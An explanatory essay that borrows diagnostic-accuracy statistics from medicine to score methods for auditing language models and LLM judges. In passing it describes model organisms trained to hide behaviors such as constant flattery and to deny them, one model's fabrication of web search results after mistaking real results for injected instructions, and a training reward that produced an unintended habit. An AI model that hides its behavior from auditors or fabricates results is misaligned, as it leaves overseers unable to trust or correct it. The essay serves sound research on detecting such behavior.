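# Imperfect reference standards in medical testing as a model for validating AI audits

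## What a reference standard is, and why auditors of language models lack one

A diagnostic accuracy study measures how well a medical test separates patients who have a disease from patients who do not. Researchers give patients the new test, use another method, called the reference standard, to find out which of them are ill, and count how often the two results match. The count is only as reliable as the reference standard. For many diseases every available method makes mistakes, and statisticians have spent decades developing ways to score new tests despite those mistakes. Auditors of large language models, the systems that write text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a similar problem. They report why a model misbehaves, often without a certain answer to compare the report with.

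### A new test and a reference that errs

Campylobacter bacteria are the most common cause of bacterial gastroenteritis worldwide. Laboratories traditionally diagnose the infection by culture, which means spreading some of the patient's stool on a plate and waiting two or three days for colonies to grow. The bacteria need low oxygen, and many die before they reach the plate. *Campylobacter culture fails to correctly detect Campylobacter* (Buss, Cresse et al., 2019) found that one day in refrigerated transport medium left 94% of the organisms unable to grow. Newer tests look for the bacterium's proteins or DNA, so they do not depend on live organisms, and some give a result within half an hour.

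Buss's team ran culture and one such test, a rapid immunoassay that detects campylobacter proteins, on 1,552 specimens from patients with diarrhea. The possible combinations of results make a two-by-two table:

| | Culture positive | Culture negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunoassay positive | 34 | 13 | 47 |
| Immunoassay negative | 1 | 1,504 | 1,505 |
| Total | 35 | 1,517 | 1,552 |

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to buy the immunoassay and treats culture results as the truth. The immunoassay is the *index test*, the test whose accuracy the hospital wants to measure. Culture is the *reference standard*, the best available way of establishing who is infected, and infection is the *target condition*. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases in which the index test is positive, here 34 of 35, or 97.1%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases in which it is negative, here 1,504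 of 1,517, or 99.1%. *Prevalence* is the share of all specimens in which the target condition is present, here 35 of 1,552, or 2.3%.

Culture confirmed only 34 of the 47 specimens that were positive on the immunoassay, so 28% of the immunoassay's positive results are false if culture is correct. But if the immunoassay is correct instead, 34/47 is the sensitivity of culture, which then misses 28% of infections. The table fits both interpretations equally well, and no calculation from its four numbers can show which is right.

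Buss and colleagues resolved the disagreements by running four molecular methods, including DNA sequencing, on every specimen that was positive on either test. The results matched the immunoassay in all 14 disputed cases. On that evidence, culture had missed 13 infections and raised one false alarm, which puts its sensitivity at 72.3% and raises the prevalence from 2.3% to 3.0%. These figures call for caution because Buss worked for the company that makes the immunoassay, and the immunoassay formed part of the new reference. The team also never ran the molecular methods on the 1,504 specimens negative on both tests, so a patient whose infection both tests missed would still count as healthy. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, analyzed 623 French patients with a statistical model that does not assume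 that any single test is always right. They estimated culture's sensitivity at 82.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 70.2% to 90.1%, so the size of the reference's error is also uncertain.

A *gold standard* is a reference standard with 100% sensitivity and specificity, meaning it makes no errors. Clinicians use the phrase more loosely. In *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues (2013) point out that expert microscopy serves as the gold standard for malaria, although the accuracy of the individual microscopist is usually unknown. A tissue sample provides the gold standard for cancer, but doctors take tissue only from patients they already strongly suspect have the disease. Latent tuberculosis has no gold standard.

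Machine learning researchers usually call the reference standard "ground truth", a term that makes it easy to forget that the standard may contain errors. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021), an article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, treats the two terms as equivalent and recommends that researchers whose comparison method does not qualify as a reference standard report agreement instead of accuracy, sensitivity or specificity.

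### Planted and natural causes

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviors. The auditor, who may be a person or another AI system, questions the model, varies the prompts and sometimes examines the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes text. The auditor then reports a behavior or its cause.

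Testing an auditing method requires knowing the right answer, and the most direct way to know it is to train a model to have a particular behavior. Sheshadri's team trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them further not to confess. Researchers call a model deliberately altered in this way a model organism, by analogy with laboratory animals in biology. An auditing agent submits ten guesses about each model, and an LLM judge, a language model that acts as grader, decides whether any guess matches the hidden behavior.

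A *planted cause* is one that researchers trained into a model on purpose. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes three planted in models that answer medical questions. One model learned to lean toward a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. To check that the planting worked, the researchers built two sets of questions that differ only in whether the triggering feature appears, and compared how often the model chose the biased answer in each. The rate should be high with the feature and low without it. If they had measured only the rate with the feature, a model that diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis in everybody would have passed. So researchers have to check a planted cause too, but the check is easy because they know what to look for.

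Researchers know by construction only about what they planted in the model. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that their base model already had, and they concede that an agent may report one of those. That finding would be real but would not count in the auditor's favor, just as detecting the 13 infections that culture missed did not count in the immunoassay's favor. Planted causes may also differ from the ones in deployed models, and Wang and colleagues note that experiments of this kind implicitly assume they don't.

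A *natural cause* is the cause of a behavior that nobody intended. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. Asked to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum, the model misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. For instance, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After an investigating agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The agent concluded that the model had relied on the suggestive names and neglected the arithmetic.

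Changing one suspected cause and measuring whether the behavior changes is a *counterfactual experiment*, and this one is unusually clean. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues do not treat their agent's written explanations as ground truth, because many of them are probably partly wrong or leave out something important. They score only against the measured outcomes of the edits. The drop from 26 to 1 is an observation, but the explanation for it comes from an investigation that could have gone wrong.

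Other researchers describe the same gap. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) justifies planting behaviors on the grounds that, with naturally occurring misalignment, the ground truth is often unknown and confounding factors are hard to control. *Model Incrimination*, which investigates the motives behind troubling actions, accepts a conclusion when independent experiments converge on it. Buss's team similarly required their immunoassay and molecular tests to agree before they declared a specimen infected.

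### How the terms carry over

To use the medical terms, auditors need a unit that can be positive or negative. The most workable unit is a behavior paired with one candidate cause, such as the misstated range paired with the parameter names.

| Term | Campylobacter study | Audit of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One stool specimen | One behavior paired with one candidate cause |
| Target condition | Infection | The candidate really drives the behavior |
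| Index test | Immunoassay | The auditing method |
| Reference standard | Culture | Whatever independent evidence exists: a record of planting, a counterfactual experiment, expert judgment |
| Sensitivity | Share of infected specimens with a positive result | Share of real causes that the method reports |
| Specificity | Share of uninfected specimens with a negative result | Share of wrong candidates that the method rejects |
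| Prevalence | Share of specimens with infection | Share of examined pairs in which the candidate is a real cause |

The reference standard must be independent of the method being tested. If an auditing method works by renaming parameters, and the reference is the same renaming experiment, the method is being checked against itself. Karvonen and colleagues therefore let the tools they evaluated read the model's activations but not edit the prompt, since a tool that could edit the prompt would obtain the answer directly.

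The target condition also needs a threshold, because a prompt feature can affect a behavior a little or a lot. Karvonen and colleagues count a candidate as a cause if the edit shifts the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as a non-cause if the shift is 15 points or less. They exclude everything in between, which makes the labels clearer but also removes the cases on which auditors are most likely to disagree.

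### Where the correspondence strains

A laboratory test for campylobacter is either positive or negative, and if it is negative the doctor can turn to a list of other known pathogens. Nobody has a list of the possible causes of a model's behavior, so the auditor has to think of the right candidate before testing it, and there is no limit to the number of wrong ones. Prevalence in an audit therefore depends on how many wrong candidates the researchers wrote down, whereas in the campylobacter study it depends on the patients who sent in specimens. Adding fifty absurd candidates would also raise the measured specificity of any method that rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues partly guard against this by taking their false candidates from hypotheses that the investigating agent had thought worth testing. The main score in AuditBench allows ten guesses at one right answer and does not penalize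 the nine wrong ones, so it resembles a sensitivity without a matching specificity.

Causes can also act together. CSET's *Why do AI systems misbehave*, from a policy research center at Georgetown University, holds that a surprising behavior rarely has just one cause, and lists the training data, the training goal, the network's architecture, the software around the model and the context of the conversation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case with several causes. The company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The instructions for that personality, which called for playful language, explained part of the habit. A reward signal in training had also favored answers with creature words, and some of the resulting text had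 gone back into later training data, which helps explain why goblins turned up for other users as well. OpenAI identifies the reward as the root cause. An auditor who named only the instructions might be half right, but a two-by-two table has no cell for that result.

Counterfactual experiments can also miss causes. If either of two sentences in a prompt is enough to produce a behavior, deleting only one of them changes nothing, so an experimenter who deletes one sentence at a time will wrongly conclude that neither causes the behavior.

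The hardest problem is probably that people can describe the cause of one behavior at several levels. In the randomNum case, the parameter names are a feature of the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also discuss published cases at other levels. In one, investigators traced a model's habit of answering English prompts in Russian to malformed training data. In another, they explained a model's skill at rhyming by an internal representation of the rhyme word, already present at the end of the previous line. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) treats edits to a prompt and edits to a model's internal components as causal interventions on the same system at different levels. On that view, an auditor who blames a phrase in the prompt and an auditor who blames the training data may both be correct, but an LLM judge with a single stored answer would mark one of them wrong. Whoever sets up the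 scoring therefore has to choose the level in advance. Karvonen and colleagues do this by accepting only explanations that prompt edits can test and excluding those about the model's internal computation or training data.

Safety researchers often care most about motive, but it is the hardest level to establish. Many motives can fit the same action, as the essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated web search results, which looked like deception. Anthropic's investigation found that the model had taken the actual results for an attempt to slip it hostile instructions, which it had been trained to ignore. According to the essay, models also may not always have coherent, humanlike motives. When they don't, a question about motive may have no true answer for a reference standard to approximate.

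Medicine has this difficulty too. Asselineau and colleagues observe that statistical models of an unobserved disease suit infections because an infection is clearly defined by the presence of the bacterium. With a vaguer condition, the model may measure something related but different. Audits of natural causes face the same risk because what they look for is also vaguely defined.

### The methods medicine has to offer

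Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reviewed 209 articles and sorted the methods into four groups by what the researcher lacks. The first has 51 statistical methods for studies in which only some patients receive the gold standard. The second has seven methods that adjust the index test's score when the reference's error rate is known. The third uses several imperfect references when the error rates are unknown. Researchers can combine them under a fixed rule (a composite reference standard), have a panel of experts judge the evidence, or fit a model that treats the true status as unobserved (latent class analysis). They can also send only the disputed cases to a further test (discrepancy analysis), but the review does not recommend this because it gives biased estimates. The fourth consists of studies of agreement, counts of positive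 results, and validation studies on subjects whose true status the researchers already know. Auditors' experiments with planted causes correspond to these validation studies. Only a small number of the methods have published clinical uses. The reviewers suspect that the mathematics is too complex and that the statisticians who devise the methods have too little contact with the clinicians who might apply them.

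## How errors in the reference distort a score, and how to correct known errors

As with campylobacter, a reference's mistakes can count against a test that is right. Lim and colleagues describe how evaluators discarded a useful antibody test (an ELISA) for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, for this reason. Among 320 patients in northeast Thailand with suspected melioidosis, the ELISA's specificity against culture was only 73.1%. Lim's team then fitted a statistical model that allowed for infections missed by culture, and the ELISA's estimated specificity rose to about 95%. The result depended on how many misses the model attributed to culture. In one version, culture had a sensitivity of 71% and the ELISA a specificity of 91%; in another, they were 65% and 98%.

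Researchers who already know how often their reference is wrong can use arithmetic to calculate and reverse the distortion, without such a model.

### A thousand behavior-cause pairs

Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 pairs of a behavior and a candidate cause, and the candidate drives the behavior in 300 of them. The auditor has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%, but the researchers scoring it don't know this. Their reference, perhaps a set of counterfactual experiments, has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. Suppose also that the auditor and the reference are *conditionally independent*, meaning that among pairs with the same true status, an error by the reference makes an error by the auditor neither more nor less likely. This assumption often fails, and a later section covers tests that make the same mistakes.

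Of the 300 real causes, the reference confirms 255, and the auditor reports 80% of those, or 204. Of the 700 wrong candidates, the reference wrongly confirms 35, and the auditor reports 10% of those, or 3.5. On average, then, the auditor and the reference agree on 207.5 positives. The same reasoning fills the other cells:

| | Reference positive | Reference negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor positive | 207.5 | 102.5 | 310 |
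| Auditor negative | 82.5 | 607.5 | 690 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

Researchers who treat the reference as the truth will compute a sensitivity of 207.5/290, or 71.6%, and a specificity of 607.5/710, or 85.6%. Errors in the reference make these figures 8.4 and 4.4 points lower than the auditor's true sensitivity and specificity.

In general, write π for the prevalence, Se and Sp for the auditor's true sensitivity and specificity, and SeR and SpR for the reference's. Then

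Apparent sensitivity = [π·Se·SeR + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)(1 − SpR)] / [π·SeR + (1 − π)(1 − SpR)]

Apparent specificity = [(1 − π)·Sp·SpR + π(1 − Se)(1 − SeR)] / [(1 − π)·SpR + π(1 − SeR)]

The apparent sensitivity is a weighted average. Among the pairs that the reference confirms, some are real causes, and the auditor reports 80% of them. The rest are the reference's false alarms, and the auditor reports only 10% of those, which is the correct thing to do but counts as missing a cause. The weights depend on prevalence, because a reference that examines few real causes produces mostly false alarms. With the same auditor and the same reference, the scores change as follows:

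| Prevalence | Share of the reference's positives that are real causes | Apparent sensitivity (true value 80%) | Apparent specificity (true value 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.2% | 43.1% | 89.4% |
| 30% | 87.9% | 71.6% | 85.6% |
| 70% | 97.5% | 78.3% | 71.2% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 79.5% | 48.9% |

When real causes are rare, the reference's false alarms badly distort the measured sensitivity but barely affect the specificity. Its misses badly distort the specificity when real causes are common. Two teams could therefore test the same auditor against the same reference and publish sensitivities of 72% and 43% only because one team had listed more wrong candidates.

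The distortion can also rank auditors in the wrong order. For example, a second auditor with a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 70% is worse than the original on both measures. But at 5% prevalence, its apparent sensitivity is 52.7%, compared with 43.1% for the original, because it flags more cases overall, including more of the reference's false alarms.

### Recovering the true values

Gart and Buck, in 1966, and Staquet and colleagues, in 1981, published formulas that undo the distortion when SeR and SpR are known. The two pairs of formulas look different, but Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, show that they are equivalent. Staquet's version is easier to use:

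Se = [SpR·P(T+) − P(T+, R−)] / [P(R+) + SpR − 1]

Sp = [SeR·P(T−) − P(T−, R+)] / [SeR − P(R+)]

Here P(T+) is the share of all pairs that the auditor reports, P(T+, R−) is the share that the auditor reports and the reference rejects, and so on. All of these come straight from the two-by-two table. With the numbers above,

Se = (0.95 × 0.310 − 0.1025) / (0.290 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.192 / 0.240 = 80%

Sp = (0.85 × 0.690 − 0.0825) / (0.85 − 0.290) = 0.504 / 0.560 = 90%

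The correction works because the reference rejects wrong candidates and real causes at different known rates, 95% and 15%. If all 310 candidates that the auditor reported were wrong, the reference would reject 95% of them, or 294.5. It rejects 102.5, which is 192 fewer. Each real cause among the 310 lowers the expected number of rejections by 0.8, so the auditor must have reported 192/0.8 = 240 real causes. The same argument gives the number of real causes in the whole set. If there were none, the reference would confirm 50 pairs by mistake. It confirms 290, an excess of 240, so there are 240/0.8 = 300 real causes. The auditor therefore found 240 of the 300, although the calculation doesn't show which pairs are the real causes.

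Brenner published another correction in 1996. In the form that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues give, it has the same structure as the equations for the apparent scores, with the apparent values put in where the true ones should be. In effect it applies the reference's errors a second time. In the example it moves the sensitivity from 71.6% down to 64.4% and the specificity from 85.6% down to 82.1%, so both end up further from the truth than if the researchers had done nothing. (Brenner also proposed a version for tests with correlated errors, which the 2021 comparison did not examine.)

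Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found the same in simulation. They drew 200 random samples at each of several sizes between 50 and 1,000, with a prevalence of 30%, and made the index test worse than, better than, or as good as the reference. Staquet's formulas came close to the true values in all three situations, but required more than about 200 cases when the index test was better. The uncorrected and Brenner-corrected sensitivities were too low by more than 10 points throughout. When the two tests' errors were correlated, both corrections performed poorly.

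The choice of correction method can greatly change the estimate, as one clinical dataset shows. Doctors had used cytology, the examination of cells under a microscope, to look for precancerous changes in the anus of patients with HIV, with punch biopsies as the reference. Earlier research put the biopsy's sensitivity at 74% and its specificity at 91%. Cytology's estimated sensitivity was 65% without correction, 50% with Brenner's correction and 89% with Staquet's. A doctor who believed the 50% estimate would never use cytology to rule the disease out. Cytology's true sensitivity in these patients is unknown, so the case for 89% depends on the simulations and on the assumption that the two tests make errors independently.

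### Low prevalence and uncertain error rates

Staquet's formulas can also give impossible values. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues warn of this when the prevalence is below 10% or above 90%. In their simulations, the average estimated sensitivity at 1% prevalence was about five trillion. In real data on two fluorescent devices that detect tooth decay, the corrected sensitivities were 104% and 109%. The reference had found decay in about 5% of the teeth in that sample.

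The cause is the denominator, which measures how far the reference's positives exceed the false alarms it would produce if there were no real causes. Among 1,000 pairs with only ten real causes, the example's reference confirms 58 on average, compared with 50 if there were none. The correction therefore depends on a difference of eight, while chance alone typically moves the count of positives by about seven. In some samples the difference is close to zero, and dividing by it gives an enormous number.

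Even with unlimited data, a small mistake about the reference's accuracy can greatly distort the auditor's estimated sensitivity when real causes are rare. At 5% prevalence, researchers who use the correct reference specificity of 95% recover the auditor's true sensitivity of 80%. If they assume 96% instead, they get 67%, and if they assume 94%, they get 102%. Researchers can tell from an impossible value that something is wrong, but not what. The assumed error rates may be wrong, the sample may be unlucky, or the tests may share errors. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found impossible values even when the tests were independent, so such a value does not prove that the tests are dependent.

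If the reference's error rates are known only roughly, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. *A Comparison of Methods to Assess Diagnostic Performance* (Umemneku Chikere, 2020) describes a method by Emerson and colleagues that produces upper and lower bounds for the index test's sensitivity and specificity. A simple version is to apply Staquet's formulas at both ends of the plausible ranges for the reference's error rates. Suppose the researchers think that the reference's specificity lies between 93% and 97% and its sensitivity between 80% and 90%. At 30% prevalence, the auditor's sensitivity then lies between 76% and 84%, and its specificity between 88% and 92%. Those ranges are narrow enough for most decisions about an auditor, but at 5% prevalence the sensitivity could be anything from 58% to 100%.

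Unlike doctors, auditors can choose their candidates. The correction would stay stable if a third or a half of the candidates were real causes, provided the wrong ones were as plausible as those an auditor would meet in practice. But nobody knows in advance which candidates are real, so researchers would have to use rough guesses to aim for the right mixture.

### Correcting a rate, and the error rates of LLM judges

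Rogan and Gladen solved a simpler problem in 1978. They wanted to know how common a condition is, given the results of a screening test that errs:

True rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The calculation of 300 real causes above is an example of this formula. The reference labeled 29% of the pairs positive, so the formula gives (0.29 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 30%.

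Researchers now apply the formula to LLM judges, with the judge as the screening test and, usually, a correct model answer as the target condition. The judge's errors distort scores even in experiments such as AuditBench, where the researchers know which causes they planted. A judge that accepts vague guesses, for example, will inflate the auditor's success rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; first version November 2025) considers a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. If a model is right 30% of the time, this judge will score it at 48%. It overstates every success rate below 75% and understates every one above. To correct this, Lee's team has people label a small calibration set, estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from those labels, and puts the estimates into the Rogan-Gladen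 formula. The confidence interval includes uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test itself. In simulations with 200 calibration labels and 1,000 test items, the 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while an interval around the uncorrected score almost never did.

On real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, the corrected intervals were also reliable, covering the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Using the judge requires human labels anyway, so people could instead label the test items themselves. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the judge is still worth using. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and more if the true rate is far from one half. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot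 Arena met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

A safety evaluator may care less about a model's exact failure rate than about whether it is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a test of this. People again label a small calibration set, 100 items in the main simulation, and the researchers use it to estimate how often the judge flags bad answers and how often it flags good ones. From these rates they calculate what share of answers the judge would flag for a model exactly at the limit. If the limit is a 25% failure rate, and the judge flags 90% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, that share is 30%. The judge then grades thousands more answers, 10,000 in the simulation, and the model is certified only if the share flagged is below 30% by a margin, which is larger when the calibration set is smaller.

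The guarantee is that the chance of certifying a model that should have failed stays near a level chosen beforehand, such as 5%. Feng and colleagues call this a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow, and they caution against relying on it with fewer than about five calibration labels or when failures are very rare. A test with estimated error rates also always rejects more good models than one with known error rates, a difference they call the "Oracle Gap". When the judge is weak, the test with estimated rates does worse than using the 100 human labels alone.

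*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for use when human labels are scarce. It estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed labels most probable. Its new feature is that each estimated error rate must stay within a range, computed from the human labels, that has a 75% probability of containing the true rate. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with rival methods. The reduction reached about 30% when the researchers also grouped the items by the judge's confidence and allowed different error rates in each group. The gains were largest with the fewest human labels.

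The method has no guarantee like the one Feng's team provides, and its limits can be wrong. Shen and colleagues prove that if researchers fix the judge's error rates at incorrect values, the bias remains no matter how much data they collect. When failures are rare, most of that bias comes from an error in the false-alarm rate, just as a small error in the reference's specificity caused most of the distortion at 5% prevalence.

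*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tests how often these corrections save work in practice. Eight models judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 combinations of judge and judged model. For each combination, the paper compares the number of human labels needed to calibrate the judge with the number needed if people checked a random sample of answers directly. Only six of the 56 combinations saved any labels, and none did on MMMU-Pro, where the questions include images. A judge's agreement with the truth was a poor guide to its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet calibrating it would take four times as many labels as checking directly. GPT-5.5 answers about 80% of the questions correctly, so a judge can often agree with the truth by accepting nearly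 every answer, while revealing little about which answers are wrong.

### Where a cause-finding reference could get its error rates

All of these corrections require known error rates. The decision chart in Umemneku Chikere's thesis recommends the correction formulas only if researchers know the accuracy of their reference. For an LLM judge, the main obstacle to measuring the error rates is the cost of human labels, because people can usually tell whether an answer is correct. For the biopsies, the doctors took the error rates from an earlier study. Neither source is available for the natural cause of a model's behavior, because labeling a candidate cause as real or wrong requires an investigation, and the accuracy of such investigations is unknown.

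The obvious way to estimate the reference procedure's error rates is to test it on models in which researchers have planted a cause. The researchers would pair each behavior with its planted cause and with several wrong candidates, then give the pairs to people who do not know which candidates are correct. Those people would run the reference procedure, such as a fixed series of counterfactual experiments. If the procedure confirmed 170 of 200 planted causes and rejected 190 of 200 wrong candidates, its sensitivity would be 85% and its specificity 95%. The researchers would then run the same procedure on natural behaviors, score their auditing methods against it, and use Staquet's formulas with these two figures to correct the scores.

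One limitation is that a sample of 200 wrong candidates gives a specificity of 95% only to within about three points either way. In the example with 30% prevalence, the auditor's corrected sensitivity could therefore be anywhere between 75% and 87%. More planted models would narrow the range.

More models of the same kind would not help, however, if the procedure's error rates are different on natural causes. Lee and colleagues show that their correction remains unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the test, as long as the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect answers are the same in both. In a simulation, they held the true rate in the test at 50% and varied the rate in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed close to the true rate, but prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative that adjusts the judge's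 score by its average error on the labeled items, did not. So the correction would still work if half the candidates in the planted experiments were real, compared with only a tenth among natural candidates. It would be biased if natural causes were harder to confirm than planted ones, or if wrong candidates were harder to reject when the cause is natural. The section on planted causes discusses reasons to expect both.

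Correcting a score with an error rate measured on a different kind of model can leave a large error. Suppose the reference procedure rejects 99% of wrong candidates on planted models but only 95% on natural ones, where several things may change at once. Researchers who use the 99% figure to correct scores on natural models will calculate that the auditor's sensitivity is 73% at 30% prevalence, when it is really 80%. At 5% prevalence they will get 47%, hardly better than the uncorrected 43%, and they will trust it more because they have corrected it.

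### Error rates that change with what the judge reads

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027; from November 2026) examines judges that read a transcript of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the agent completed its task. Evaluators commonly measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every agent. Those rates can be wrong for a particular agent, even if the judge doesn't know which agent it is grading, because agents produce different transcripts. If the judge errs more on long transcripts, for example, it will have a different error rate for an agent that takes many steps.

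The paper gives the resulting bias of the Rogan-Gladen estimate exactly. Let π be the true rate, Se₀ and Sp₀ the judge's accuracy on the calibration transcripts, and Se₁ and Sp₁ its accuracy on the new agent's transcripts. With unlimited data, the corrected rate is wrong by

[π(Se₁ − Se₀) + (1 − π)(Sp₀ − Sp₁)] / (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1)

The formula also applies to a reference that identifies causes. If a procedure confirms 85% of planted causes but only 60% of natural ones, and rejects 95% of wrong candidates in both settings, then correcting with the planted-cause rates turns a true prevalence of 30% among natural candidates into an estimate of 20.6%. The two terms can also cancel, so a correction may be right by luck.

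As a warning, Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges on AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-browsing transcripts with expert labels. The judges recognized between 84% and 88% of successes on the shortest third of the transcripts, but between 18% and 48% on the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun that analysis and do not claim that length itself causes the decline, since long transcripts may record harder tasks. Whatever the cause, an error rate measured on short transcripts would be wrong for long ones.

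They then simulated four agents and gave the correction the judge's exact, rather than estimated, average error rates on the calibration transcripts. The corrected estimates were still off by as much as 24.5 points, and in 250 repetitions the correction never put the four agents in the right order. Asking the judge several times and taking the majority answer is not a general remedy either, because it raises accuracy where the judge is usually right but lowers it where the judge is usually wrong.

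They advise evaluators to group the transcripts by features that might affect the judge, such as length and type of task, and to apply the correction separately in each group where the calibration set includes both successes and failures. For the other groups, evaluators should assume the true success rate could be anything from 0% to 100% and report the final result as a range. In one of their examples, the calibration set covered 80% of an agent's transcripts. The covered part contributed 44.5 percentage points to the success rate, and the remaining 20% could add between 0 and 20 points, so the result was 44.5% to 64.5%. The true value was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short transcripts to the rest would have given 43.1%, which is below the range.

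Auditors could do the same with kinds of cause. Suppose 60% of the candidates in a set concern features of the prompt, for which researchers have built planted models, and 40% concern the training data, for which they have not. If the corrected share of real causes in the prompt group is 30%, that group contributes 18 percentage points to the overall share, which lies between 18% and 58% depending on how many of the training-data candidates are real. This range is too wide to be of much use, but it shows which planted models to build next. Finer divisions need many more labels. When Ameur's team split the transcripts into 48 groups, 600 calibration labels covered only 21% of the cases adequately, and 4,800 labels covered 80%.

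When there is money for human labels, Ameur and colleagues prefer not to carry error rates over. Evaluators would instead have experts label a random sample of the new agent's own transcripts, then use those labels to adjust the judge's verdicts on the rest. In their simulations, labeling 12% of the transcripts gave an average error of about two points. But the method treats the expert labels as correct. An auditor could also draw a random sample of natural behaviors and investigate them as thoroughly as possible, but the investigators would still sometimes be wrong, and no one could say how often.

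## Combining several imperfect references by rule or by panel

Researchers can combine several imperfect references into one verdict even when they don't know how often any of them is wrong. In 1999 the statisticians Alonzo and Pepe described one way to do this, the *composite reference standard*. Researchers give every patient the same set of imperfect tests, called components, and use a fixed rule to turn each combination of results into "disease" or "no disease". They then score the index test against these verdicts.

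An audit could use the same method. Suppose a customer-service model switches to legal language whenever a customer mentions a refund, and an auditing tool reports that the model has learned to associate the word "refund" with legal text. Investigators can check this candidate cause in three ways without using the tool:

- **Prompt edit:** they replace "refund" with "money back" and measure whether the legal language disappears.
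- **Training-data search:** they check whether "refund" appears in legal documents far more often than other customer-service words do.
- **Developer's account:** the people who trained the model judge from their own records, without seeing the tool's report, whether this association is the cause.

Each check gives a yes or a no, using a threshold that the investigators set beforehand.

### Three rules and their error rates

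The simplest rules are "any positive", which confirms a candidate if at least one component does, "all positive", which requires every component to agree, and majority vote. If the components are conditionally independent, their error rates determine the error rates of the composite:

Any positive: Se = 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂)(1 − Se₃), and Sp = Sp₁·Sp₂·Sp₃

All positive: Se = Se₁·Se₂·Se₃, and Sp = 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − Sp₃)

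Majority of three equally accurate components: Se = Se₁³ + 3·Se₁²(1 − Se₁), and Sp = Sp₁³ + 3·Sp₁²(1 − Sp₁)

Nobody has measured how accurate the three checks are, so we assume for illustration that each has 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The investigators apply the checks to 1,000 behavior-cause pairs, and the cause is real in 100 of them, a prevalence of 10%.

| Reference | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real causes confirmed (of 100) | Wrong candidates confirmed (of 900) | Share of confirmations that are false |
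|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 70% | 95% | 70 | 45 | 39% |
| Any positive | 97.3% | 85.7% | 97.3 | 128.4 | 57% |
| All positive | 34.3% | 99.99% | 34.3 | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| Majority | 78.4% | 99.3% | 78.4 | 6.5 | 8% |

The "any positive" rule finds nearly every real cause, but more than half of its confirmations are false, because each of the 900 wrong candidates has three chances to cause a false alarm. The "all positive" rule makes almost no false confirmations but misses two thirds of the real causes. The majority rule finds more real causes than a single check and makes fewer false confirmations.

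Medical researchers often choose "any positive" because they worry most about missed cases. Tuberculosis is hard to confirm in children, and Dendukuri and colleagues describe a South African study that counted a child as having it if culture, smear microscopy, a chest X-ray or a skin test was positive. Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues (2013), in *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, show how much the choice of rule matters. Their example is based on a rapid test for trichomoniasis, a sexually transmitted infection, and the reference combines culture and microscopy. In the same 100 patients, the rapid test has a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 98% under "any positive", but 96% and 80% under "all positive".

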